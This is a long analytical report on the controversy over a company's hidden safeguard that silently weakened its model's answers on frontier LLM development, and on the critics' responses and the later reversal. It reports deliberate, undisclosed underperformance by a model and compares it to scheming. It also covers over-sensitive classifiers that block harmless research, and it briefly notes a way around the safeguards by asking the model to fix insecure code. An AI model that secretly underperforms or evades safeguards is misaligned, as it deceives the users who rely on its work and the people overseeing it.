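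The frontier would also advance, probably faster, if everyone could use Fable 5 for this work. Howard is therefore right about safety only if concentrated power is more dangerous than a faster race. But he identified a real inconsistency. If Anthropic is worried about the overall pace of AI development, its own research adds to that pace more than almost any customer's does, and the restriction does not limit that research.

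Anthropic had offered something like a reply in section 6.2 of the February report, arguing that a company at the frontier can test safety methods under realistic conditions, make them cheap enough for others to adopt, and advise governments with more credibility. It added that it did not want to preserve its position "at all costs". The argument resembles Kirsch's that the best-governed company should lead. It is a decent defence of Anthropic's decision to build frontier models, but it does not explain why others should get less help, because Anthropic can publish safety methods and advise governments whether or not its rivals use Claude.

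A lead would improve safety more directly if Anthropic used it to pause development and do safety work. Transformer reports that some people attribute this motive to the company. But in February Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By that reasoning, a pause would do less harm if Anthropic had a large enough lead. Without a commitment, though, outsiders have to trust that Anthropic would use its lead this way.

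Howard's point about power also needs qualifying, because the biggest rivals can use their own models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models. The restriction probably has little effect on such a company and more on start-ups and academic groups, which have no frontier model of their own and are also less likely to build the dangerous systems that Anthropic worries about. It widens the gap between the few largest laboratories and everyone else more than any other gap.

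That gap may also be larger than customers can see. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. Public access to Anthropic's newest product is therefore not the same as access to its best tools, though the disclosure does not prove that Anthropic uses Model 2 to pull ahead.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The policy could damage the credibility of AI safety in this way even if Anthropic is sincere. When a safety measure also hinders competitors, people who already suspect labs of protecting a monopoly will take it as confirmation, and they may then dismiss better-founded warnings.

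The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. The competing-use clause is at least two years older than the safeguard, and OpenAI and Google have similar clauses, so ordinary commercial interest is enough to explain the ban. The launch also came shortly after Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. But a company that only wanted to hinder its rivals could have left the paragraph out of the card and restricted far more of their work than pretraining, training infrastructure and chips.

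In *Stratechery*, the analyst Ben Thompson assumed Anthropic was sincere and found that more worrying. He did not blame the company for refusing to help competitors, but he inferred from the policy that it thinks nobody else should build frontier language models. He feared what people convinced of their own good intentions might do with so much power. His inference goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's stated worry was about developers without matching safeguards, and a company can refuse to help competitors without believing that they should not exist.

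Transformer drew a better conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argued that since a well-meaning company and a power-seeking one could have adopted the same restriction, it is more useful to ask who should control access to the best models. The newsletter had no ready answer, because a government that forces a company to sell to its competitors creates other problems.

### Does Anthropic owe something to open research?

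The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, argued that Anthropic was closing off a field it had benefited from. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from his former team, Google Brain, which freely published the paper describing it. He asked readers to imagine that Microsoft forbade people to write competing software with its tools, or that Google forbade them to use its search engine to research rival ones. He accepted Fable 5's limits on hacking and biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's safety argument against helping other AI developers "rang hollow".

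Anthropic's debt to public research is real, but it is hard to derive an obligation from it. Google published a paper that anyone could read, whereas Anthropic rents out a service that does part of the work. Someone who has learned from public research does not usually have to work for a competitor. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had been stopping others from using published research, but it was not.

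Ng's comparisons are more persuasive, because Claude too is a general-purpose tool on which many businesses depend. But Claude can help design the models that might replace it, which a word processor cannot do. Google is also an awkward example, since its Gemini API terms already forbade customers to develop competing models. If Ng's principle is right, such bans are wrong even though they are common among the largest AI companies, and Anthropic differed only in using a classifier to enforce its own.

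He also warned that the restriction could backfire. China sped up its efforts to make semiconductors after the United States limited its access to them. Developers who cannot rely on Claude may likewise put more money into open models, including those developers Anthropic least wants to help. This is a serious objection to any restriction meant to slow others down. It is hard to test here because the US government's order against Fable 5 followed within days and gave foreign customers a much stronger reason to seek alternatives. Ng himself attributed the effect to both the restriction and the order.

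Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view of the restriction. He thought Anthropic had every right to keep its best product from people who wanted to build a competitor with it, even if the motive was partly commercial. If that is right, Anthropic does not need a safety argument for the restriction. But Anthropic does not treat frontier AI as an ordinary product when it asks governments to regulate it, and a company that warns of risks to the whole world invites more questions about whom it serves than an ordinary software company does.

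### Was there a good reason to hide the limit?

Anthropic's case for secrecy rests on ClaudeDevs' warning that visible safeguards have to catch more harmless requests, because users can learn from the notices how to evade them. Visible safeguards also take longer to build. A hidden classifier can stay narrow, so by this reasoning secrecy protected ordinary researchers from unnecessary blocks.

The reasoning is sound but limited. Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but accepted that this reasoning was Anthropic's real motive. He also pointed out that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain outputs without telling users each time, so critics could not reasonably demand complete transparency.

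But users can usually tell when a model is evading questions about sex or violence. When a model appears to be trying its best but writes slow training code, the slowness looks like an ordinary mistake, and the user may build on the code for weeks.

Anthropic's choices in other areas weaken its case further. It notified users whenever a request triggered the biology or cybersecurity classifiers, even though it feared far worse consequences from evasion there. It accepted that this required a broad classifier and many false alarms. It could have done the same for AI development, as it did two days later. Secrecy was therefore hardly necessary, but it was a way to launch with fewer complaints about blocked requests.

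Secrecy would have protected the safeguard to some extent, but it was likely to mislead harmless users more reliably than dangerous ones. Anthropic had announced in the card that the limit existed, so a determined competitor knew to look for it. A large laboratory can also measure the quality of the code it receives and compare it with the alternatives. A doctoral student with one project and no means of comparison is much easier to deceive.

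It also affected customers who had nothing to do with language models, because they could now wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. Thompson noted that Anthropic had recently fallen out with the US Department of War, which wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, because Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics had called the company a risk to the government's supply chain. When Anthropic quietly weakened Fable 5 to suit its own policy, it showed that it was able and willing to do what those critics feared.

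Anthropic conceded the point when it told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The phrase is accurate, since secrecy did have a benefit. Anthropic considered the false alarms that secrecy would prevent but gave too little weight to the trust it would lose.

### What can each reason justify?

| Reason | A restriction | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| AI development in general may be moving too fast | No, because Anthropic exempts its own research | No |
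| Less careful developers could catch up | Partly, but the classifier does not check how careful they are | No |
| Fable 5 speeds up AI engineering | Yes, for specific engineering tasks | No |
| A contract does not stop those most willing to break it | Yes, if the ban itself is reasonable | No |
| Foreign adversaries could benefit | Yes, for those users and for open-weight models near the frontier | Weakly |
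| Anthropic does not want to help competitors | Yes, as ordinary commercial policy | No |
| Users can probe a visible safeguard | No, it concerns only the method | Weakly, and the loss of trust outweighs it |

The point about contracts needs the qualification in the table, because a better way to enforce a rule doesn't justify the rule. It also leaves Anthropic several methods besides hidden weakening. Mowshowitz suggested removing offenders from Fable 5, banning their accounts, or admitting only approved users to the restricted work. The best argument for acting on the request itself is that account bans would do little against a foreign adversary who can open new accounts, but a visible refusal also acts on the request.

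## How did academic and open-model researchers respond?

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the fullest response by an open-model researcher, could have accepted a visible refusal. In the second of his two essays, written after Anthropic's reversal, he said he had expected the company to restrict AI research eventually. He was sad to lose the newest model for such work, but the hidden weakening damaged his trust in Anthropic more than the loss of access did. Other researchers would have objected even if Anthropic had told users about the restriction, because they wanted the model for their work or feared that a few companies would end up doing all the important AI research.

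### Secrecy

On launch day, Lambert had written in Interconnects that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". Researchers usually call a model misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Fable 5 was not misaligned in that sense, because it did what Anthropic had set it up to do, but Lambert was judging it as a user. He also feared the precedent could lead to a model that quietly manipulates a workplace it classifies as using AI unsafely, though he made clear that Anthropic had not done this.

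*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expresses the same worry more carefully. It compares the limit to scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own goal. Here the company had the hidden goal, but the user would see much the same thing. The essay concludes that people should ask whether a laboratory is aligned with humanity, as well as whether its model is aligned with the user. It does not accuse Anthropic of failing that test, and grants that withholding help from competitors is very different from plotting against humanity.

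Zvi Mowshowitz was less sympathetic to this criticism. He asked whether anyone would require a human executive assistant to be loyal to whatever the boss wanted. That is a fair reply to people who object to refusals, but most employers would soon fire an assistant who pretended to do a job properly while deliberately doing it badly. Mowshowitz also called the secrecy a serious mistake, so he and Lambert differ mainly over how long it should count against Anthropic.

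Elie Bakouch, another open-model researcher, feared that users would remain suspicious. Lambert agreed and wrote of a permanent loss of trust. He added that people will not learn to use an AI system safely without clear information about how it works. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved within days and expected some protesters to stay angry whatever the company did. Nobody has measured who was right, and usage figures would not settle it, since people often keep using products they distrust.

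The LessWrong essay also describes a practical problem with hiding the limit. Users had often complained when earlier classifiers blocked harmless requests, and their complaints had helped Anthropic make the classifiers more precise. Users can't complain about a block they can't see, so Anthropic would have had less reason to correct its mistakes. It could also have widened the limit without outsiders noticing, because users who got worse answers might have blamed an ordinary decline in the model. This argument is more convincing than the one about misalignment because it holds even if everyone at Anthropic meant well.

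According to Robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv objected that a researcher who gets a silently weakened answer cannot tell whether a failed result is due to the idea, the implementation or the provider, and ended its statement with "That is not safety." Suppose a team tests a new training method with code from Fable 5, and the method does badly because the code is poor. The team may well drop a good idea, and other researchers would probably never hear of it, because people seldom publish failures.

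### Lost access

Lambert complained on X about both the secrecy and the loss of access. Goldman quoted him as calling it "appalling" to have the best models underhandedly pulled away from his work. He thought this showed that Anthropic was "anti-science", and therefore also against progress and safety. Machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, Vincent Weisser of Prime Intellect, and staff at Hugging Face also objected to losing access.

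Researchers missed out on an improvement they had expected, but they lost little that they already had. Opus 4.8 was still available on the same conditions as before, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic had ever used a model of Fable 5's class. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that people might have been pleased if Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as an early, limited version of Mythos. Someone replied in the thread that AI researchers were used to working with each new model as soon as it came out, so they naturally compared this release with earlier ones.

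But researchers also compete with one another, so a start-up without the full model falls further behind even though its tools are no worse than they were in May.

### Research in a few companies

Will Brown, Weisser's colleague, told Wired that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who co-founded the start-up World Labs, and the former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur objected to the concentration of science in a few companies.

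Neyshabur joked that Fable 5 would turn away people working on AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. This was not literally true, since Anthropic had not aimed the hidden limit at medical research. In a more serious post, he said he had been arguing for eight months that AI companies were heading this way, and that concentrating such capabilities slowed scientific progress and was "net negative for humanity". As a former insider, he may have had good reasons for this judgement, but he does not give them in the posts Goldman quoted.

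Lambert's reason was that "you cannot have science advance only within a monolith." In his view, a scientific community gradually accepts ideas after independent researchers have evaluated them. He thought many people misunderstand this when they expect the leading companies to mediate all major scientific advances. They expect it because those companies have the best models and enough computing power to run them on hard problems.

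That is a good argument against letting one company do all the research, but the restriction was a fairly small step toward that. Outsiders could still publish, run open models and use Fable 5 to check most kinds of result. Cost probably shuts out more of them than the restriction did. Lambert (2026) warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk at Cornell University, that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, as pretraining had already become by early 2023. He thought money and commitment could solve this.

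The LessWrong writer was more troubled by how few people had made the decision. Overnight, a small group at Anthropic had moved AI research from the normal uses of Claude into the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The writer also compared the policy to pulling up a ladder, because a model that speeds up AI development helps whoever has it stay ahead. The complaint about who decided holds however useful Fable 5 is, but the ladder comparison depends on how much the model speeds up the restricted work and whether the people hindered by the policy had any chance of catching up.

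### Safety research

According to the LessWrong essay, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents. In the day after the release, its writer talked to many friends who do such research. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the hidden limit, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. The writer cited interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata as another example.

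Cammarata may have got over his doubts quickly. A user identified only as "Nick" in Mowshowitz's post, who could be Cammarata, said that Fable 5 helped with interpretability as long as he kept mentioning safety.

These accounts come from one circle of friends and cover a short period. Researchers who avoided Fable 5 because of the hidden limit could have missed only a few days of using it before the government's order took it offline. Any who stayed away after it returned had a different reason, such as the visible restriction or a lasting distrust of the company.

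### What the critics did and asked for

The researcher Finbarr Timbers said he would try moving to Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. It is not known whether he stayed with it. Moving would have avoided Anthropic's classifier, but perhaps not the kind of ban behind it, since OpenAI has had a similar one.

It would be hard to find out how many others left in protest. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, so even satisfied users had to use something else for more than two weeks. Some who never came back may have wanted a supplier whose models the US government was less likely to switch off.

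Lambert got the first thing he asked for, a visible fallback. Anthropic has not dropped the restriction itself, as Willison wanted.

In his second essay Lambert went further and said Anthropic should have set up a programme to give researchers in the wider AI community, such as academics and non-profit workers like himself, access without the safeguards. The company would have to know who its customers were, but he saw no good reason to exclude such people.

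Anthropic was already planning such access in biology and, according to AI News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access*, in cybersecurity. On launch day, it told Axios that it had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. There is no sign that Anthropic has since opened such a programme for AI researchers.

Lambert's proposal is sensible for academics who study models, but it is harder to apply to people who build open-weight ones, because checking a non-profit's identity doesn't control who downloads its model. This problem affects Lambert himself, whose work is meant to improve open models. Anthropic could instead offer access for particular projects, but it would then have to judge outsiders' research plans, which is close to the role Lambert does not want it to have.

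### Did open models get more support?

Others called for more investment in open models. Some has followed, but there is little evidence that the protest caused it.

Lambert wrote on 9 June that Anthropic's actions had galvanised his peers, but his own next step seems to have been under way already. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects before the dispute, he wrote that he meant to keep working for the open ecosystem. An early copy of the Hugging Face page for Trillium Labs, which dates from about May judging by the age it gives for one of his papers, lists him as the only member. By November he was executive director of Trillium Labs, which Lambert (2026) called his new post-training non-profit in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*.

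In August, Ai2 (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Hugging Face, which was roughly tripling the institute's storage there to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on download speed. Outsiders can now more easily download Ai2's largest datasets and the intermediate versions of its models. The announcement does not connect the partnership to the dispute, and the added storage does not fund training runs.

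The clearest progress came at the end of the year. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) discussed Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon. According to the transcript on radio.dk, Ergo was the first American open-weight model to come about as close to the frontier as Chinese ones usually do. Lambert was cautiously very optimistic. But a company of Amazon's size has its own reasons to release a model, and nothing connects Ergo to the June dispute.

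Nvidia has an even plainer commercial motive for supporting open models. The company had released its flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before Fable 5 came out. Lambert (2026) explained in *Interconnects* on 14 November that if a few large customers come to dominate AI, they may design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. He was writing about the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which he considered a major setback for American open models. Two weeks later he still thought it was unclear who would pay for the next generations of these models.

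### How representative were the critics?

The LessWrong writer described the backlash as seemingly unanimous outside Anthropic, and Lambert used the word "unanimous" about his peers, but both were describing the people they knew or followed. Most of the evidence is posts on X, where angry posts usually spread further than indifferent ones, and journalists then quoted the most striking ones.

Many of the critics also had a stake in the dispute. Brown and Weisser work for a company that trains open models, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing them. Boaz Barak, whom the LessWrong essay lists among the critics, is a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they do make the critics a poor sample of AI researchers, most of whom do not build general-purpose language models.

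Some of the anger predated Fable 5. Mowshowitz quoted Dean Ball's remark that the affair was reviving the coalition against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Mowshowitz saw Lambert's essay as another example. But Goldman found that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected, which the old dispute over regulation does not explain.

Several well-known people did not join the criticism. Ethan Mollick said nothing about the restriction, but he studies AI's effects on work and innovation, so it probably made little difference to him and his silence is not an endorsement. Andrej Karpathy complained only that the safeguards were oversensitive, but he had just joined Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the writers Timothy Lee and Tom Lee were at first confused by the size of the reaction. Their response may be more informative because they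 neither worked for Anthropic nor built rival models.

The remaining restriction may affect Chinese laboratories most. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that experts expected the restriction to make work harder for Chinese AI developers despite the partial reversal. Researchers at those companies hardly appear in American coverage of the protest.

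No university or scholarly society appears to have issued a statement. alphaXiv came closest, but it is a platform for research papers and does not represent the academics who use it. There also seems to be no survey of academics on the subject. A useful survey would need separate questions about the secrecy and the restriction, since someone like Lambert would give quite different answers to the two, and would need to include researchers who had never heard of page 13.

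## Why did the complaint spread so fast, and what did Anthropic reverse?

A Hacker News thread about Anthropic's system card opened at 4:58 pm on 9 June, apparently in UTC. At 5:50 pm, a reader quoted the card's most damaging paragraph, from page 13. Less than 34 hours later, Willison linked to Wired's story that Anthropic would make the limit visible.

The times are on record, but nobody has traced how the complaint passed from one reader to the next. Any explanation of why it spread so fast is therefore an inference, and some inferences have better support than others.

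### What made the complaint travel

In one paragraph of the system card, Anthropic named the restricted work, listed the methods and stated that users would not see them. Critics didn't need an experiment or a leak, and Anthropic could not dispute the wording. This explains how the complaint could spread quickly, but not why people were angry, since most paragraphs in a system card are just as easy to copy.

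The paragraph's position in the card may have added to the anger. Goldman described it as buried, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it fell "under the fold". In the launch post, Anthropic claimed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. But a session weakened by the hidden limit also involved no fallback, so readers relying on the post would have counted it as unaffected. Such sessions were rare by Anthropic's estimate, so the claim was nearly right on average, but it was misleading for customers who built language models.

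Some developers already distrusted Anthropic. According to Goldman, the company had faced a wave of complaints earlier in the year after quietly changing Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. Now Anthropic had stated in writing that it would deliberately weaken some of a model's answers without notice.

Many of the people who read a system card on launch day work on language models and use Claude to do it. The hidden limit therefore probably threatened a much larger share of the card's readers than of Anthropic's customers, and the estimate that it would affect 0.03% of traffic did little to reassure those readers.

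Secrecy also made more users feel affected, because none of them could rule out the limit as a cause of bad answers. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers to programming questions are bad for ordinary reasons, and every answer the limit affects is bad too. If the limit affects 0.03% of a customer's requests, it causes about 0.6% of that customer's bad answers. If it affects 30%, which was possible for a laboratory according to Anthropic's figures, it causes about 90% of them. A customer looking at one bad answer could not tell which case applied. If the safeguard had been visible, a customer who saw no notice would have known that the limit had not affected the answer.

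The milder reaction to Fable 5's other safeguards supports this explanation. Lambert noted on launch day that examples of the biology and cybersecurity filters were already spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. He found them frustrating but accepted them. The comparison is imperfect, because people more readily accept limits on help with weapons than on help with AI research.

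Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its product page does not mention the restriction on frontier LLM development, although the restriction still applies. No protest like the one in June appears to have followed. This is weak evidence that leaving a restriction out of launch material matters less than hiding it from users, because by November the block was visible but also no longer new.

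The critics also came from groups that often disagree. Many of the safety experts who usually side with Anthropic work on detecting hidden behaviour in models, so they had their own reason to join the open-model researchers in criticising the company.

Anthropic's confidential stock-market filing is the weakest of the likely causes. It gave journalists a business angle and critics a commercial motive to cite, but the main objections would have been the same without it.

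News of the reversal then spread the complaint further. People who do not follow AI newsletters may well have first heard of the hidden limit when general technology sites reported that Anthropic was dropping it. Dent wrote that the company was reversing a policy that had hampered researchers, under a subheading that called the episode a bad look for a company proud of its ties to academics. Someone who read only such a summary could easily conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn the whole restriction.

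### Why Anthropic gave way so quickly

Anthropic explained the reversal in statements to Wired and Fortune and in the ClaudeDevs post. In each, it admitted to "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for not getting the balance right. The apology was for the secrecy, and Anthropic did not say the restriction itself was a mistake.

Anthropic also warned in its statement to Goldman at Fortune that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats". The ClaudeDevs post gave a compatible reason, that people can probe a visible safeguard, but only the post's reason relates to the change Anthropic was making.

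These statements support two of the suggested causes. In the post, which Willison reproduced, ClaudeDevs conceded the complaint about secrecy by telling users that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". ClaudeDevs also said the new arrangement was the same as the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic already had a remedy available.

Anthropic's documentation gives some further support. The company uses dates to label versions of its server-side fallback, which retries a refused API request on another model. The earliest version in the documentation is dated 1 June 2026, eight days before the launch. That date may not match the version's release date, and ClaudeDevs said that reasons for refusals would take a few more days to reach this feature. Still, Anthropic mostly had to connect one more classifier to a system it had already built.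 If the remedy had needed months of work, the company might have defended the secrecy for longer.

Anthropic did not mention the launch post, the earlier complaints about Claude Code or the stock-market filing, and it named no critics. Any of these could still have influenced the reversal, since a company in the middle of a controversy may not disclose all its motives. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic fixed its mistake within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. The timing strongly suggests that the reaction mattered, but it does not show whose objections counted most.

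Kirsch posted his reply about 17 and a half hours before Willison linked to Wired's story, but no evidence besides this timing ties it to the reversal. His point also would not have led Anthropic to this decision. If the terms already forbade the work, that is a reason to enforce them, but not a reason to tell users when Anthropic does so.

Will Brown's argument that capability and alignment research are coupled doesn't fit the outcome much better. Accepting it would have given Anthropic a reason to narrow or drop the restriction. Instead, Anthropic kept the same three examples of restricted work and changed how it treated a flagged request. It acted on the more modest objection that a company restricting this work should at least do so openly.

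### What changed on 11 June

Anthropic withdrew the parts of the policy that users could not see and kept the prohibition behind them.

| Part of the policy | Outcome | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Withdrawn | A notice in the apps and a stated reason on the API |
| Silent weakening of Fable 5's answers | Withdrawn | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal |
| Block on full help with frontier LLM development | Kept | The same three examples of restricted work |
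| Competing-use clause | Kept | The same wording |

Fortune (2026) reported that the critics had won "at least part of what they were asking for": visibility. Anthropic would still downgrade some requests, partly because of its terms. The article also quoted a critic who wanted the company with the top-ranked model to stop using it for frontier AI research while everyone else kept access, but Anthropic did not offer this.

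In the revised card, Anthropic recorded the change in a changelog that also covers mislabelled charts and a switch to American spelling. The changelog lists four edits about the safeguard:

- Anthropic rewrote section 1.5 to describe a fallback to an Opus model.
- It deleted the footnote about the alignment of models with the first version of the safeguards.
- It deleted the word "further" from the passage on the risk to other AI developers, because these safeguards no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others.
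- It made clear in section 7.6 that the model welfare concerns were about the first version.

The third edit is Anthropic's clearest statement of what it had changed. The restriction on frontier LLM development was now an ordinary safeguard that worked like the ones for biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic also left its estimate of 0.03% of traffic out of the new section 1.5 and didn't list the omission in the changelog. The old figure was probably too low for the visible version, which had to catch more harmless requests. But Anthropic published no new figure, so outsiders couldn't tell how much less precise the safeguard would be.

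Anthropic justified the measures in section 1.5 by the risk of speeding up less careful developers, but it calls them "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of section 7.6. The API documentation now also ties the refusal category for this work to the commercial terms, so a customer who looks up why Fable 5 refused finds a contractual reason and has to look elsewhere for the safety argument. This makes the suspicions of a commercial motive easier to understand, though it doesn't prove that the safety argument was a pretext, since one restriction can serve both purposes.

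The announcement that flagged requests would "visibly fall back" also simplified the actual arrangement. In Claude's own apps, an Opus model answers and the user sees which one. On the API, Fable 5 refuses the request and returns a reason, and another model answers only if the developer has set up a fallback. Without one, the developer gets no answer, whereas the old hidden limit at least produced one. The new version is still easier to work with, because the developer knows there is a problem and can send the request to another model.

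A flag can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch. The user can go back to Fable, but the flagged request may trigger the safeguard again if it is still in the conversation. On the API, if a customer uses the server-side fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A false positive early in a long programming session could therefore leave a researcher without Fable for much of the session.

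Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword it. They can also report a mistaken block, which Anthropic says helps it narrow the safeguards.

### The safeguard from June to December

Anthropic had little time to learn from these reports at first, because US export controls took both models offline on 12 June. Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, as Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173*. Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

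The biology safeguard changed most over the summer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, though it continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. There is no sign of a comparable announcement about frontier LLM development, which may reflect how the two safeguards started out. The biology classifier had been blocking school-level questions, so Anthropic could remove many false positives without giving up much protection. The restriction on AI work was narrower from the start, and few users would have noticed an improvement.

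On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. In the summary and introduction of the model's system card, Anthropic named biology and cybersecurity as the areas with additional safeguards. It reported that the new cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. None of the new card's headings corresponds to the section on novel safeguards in which Anthropic had described the research restriction in June.

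At the start of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again presents biology and cybersecurity as the areas that separate the public model from the restricted one. A reader of these announcements could easily think the research restriction had disappeared.

Anthropic's help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that may fall back to another model.

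The fallback model has changed, though. Opus 5 now answers flagged requests about frontier LLM development, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. In the June card, Anthropic had promised a fallback to the most recent Opus model, which by November was Opus 5.5. On two coding tests on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and 62.3%, compared with 49.1% and 69.9% for Fable 5.2. A user might therefore lose less by choosing Opus 5.5 manually than by accepting the automatic fallback, but only if Opus 5.5 accepted the request. It has its own safety classifiers, and the documentation does not say whether they cover frontier LLM development.

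Anthropic still publishes no error rate for this safeguard. Its help page lists frontier LLM development among the categories with the lowest false positive *rates*, while its developer documentation refers to low *volumes* of false positives. As with the original 0.03%, the volume could be low and many of the flags could still be mistaken. Machine learning researchers can't learn from either claim how often harmless work in their field gets blocked.

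Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists can do so through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic also plans to consider wider access for biology and defensive cybersecurity research. It lists no such programme for people who study or build AI models and has not published plans for one.

Yet Anthropic wants machine learning researchers as customers. On its product page, Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for research loops in which the model runs ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) and improves the results step by step. Much ordinary research on small models fits this description. A team that trains a large model across thousands of chips is more likely to run into the block.

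If the classifier stops such a team by mistake, the team can send feedback, reword the request or use another model. A company on the commercial terms could also ask Anthropic to approve its project. Approval would make an exception to the contract, but Anthropic does not say that it would also exempt the company from the classifier.
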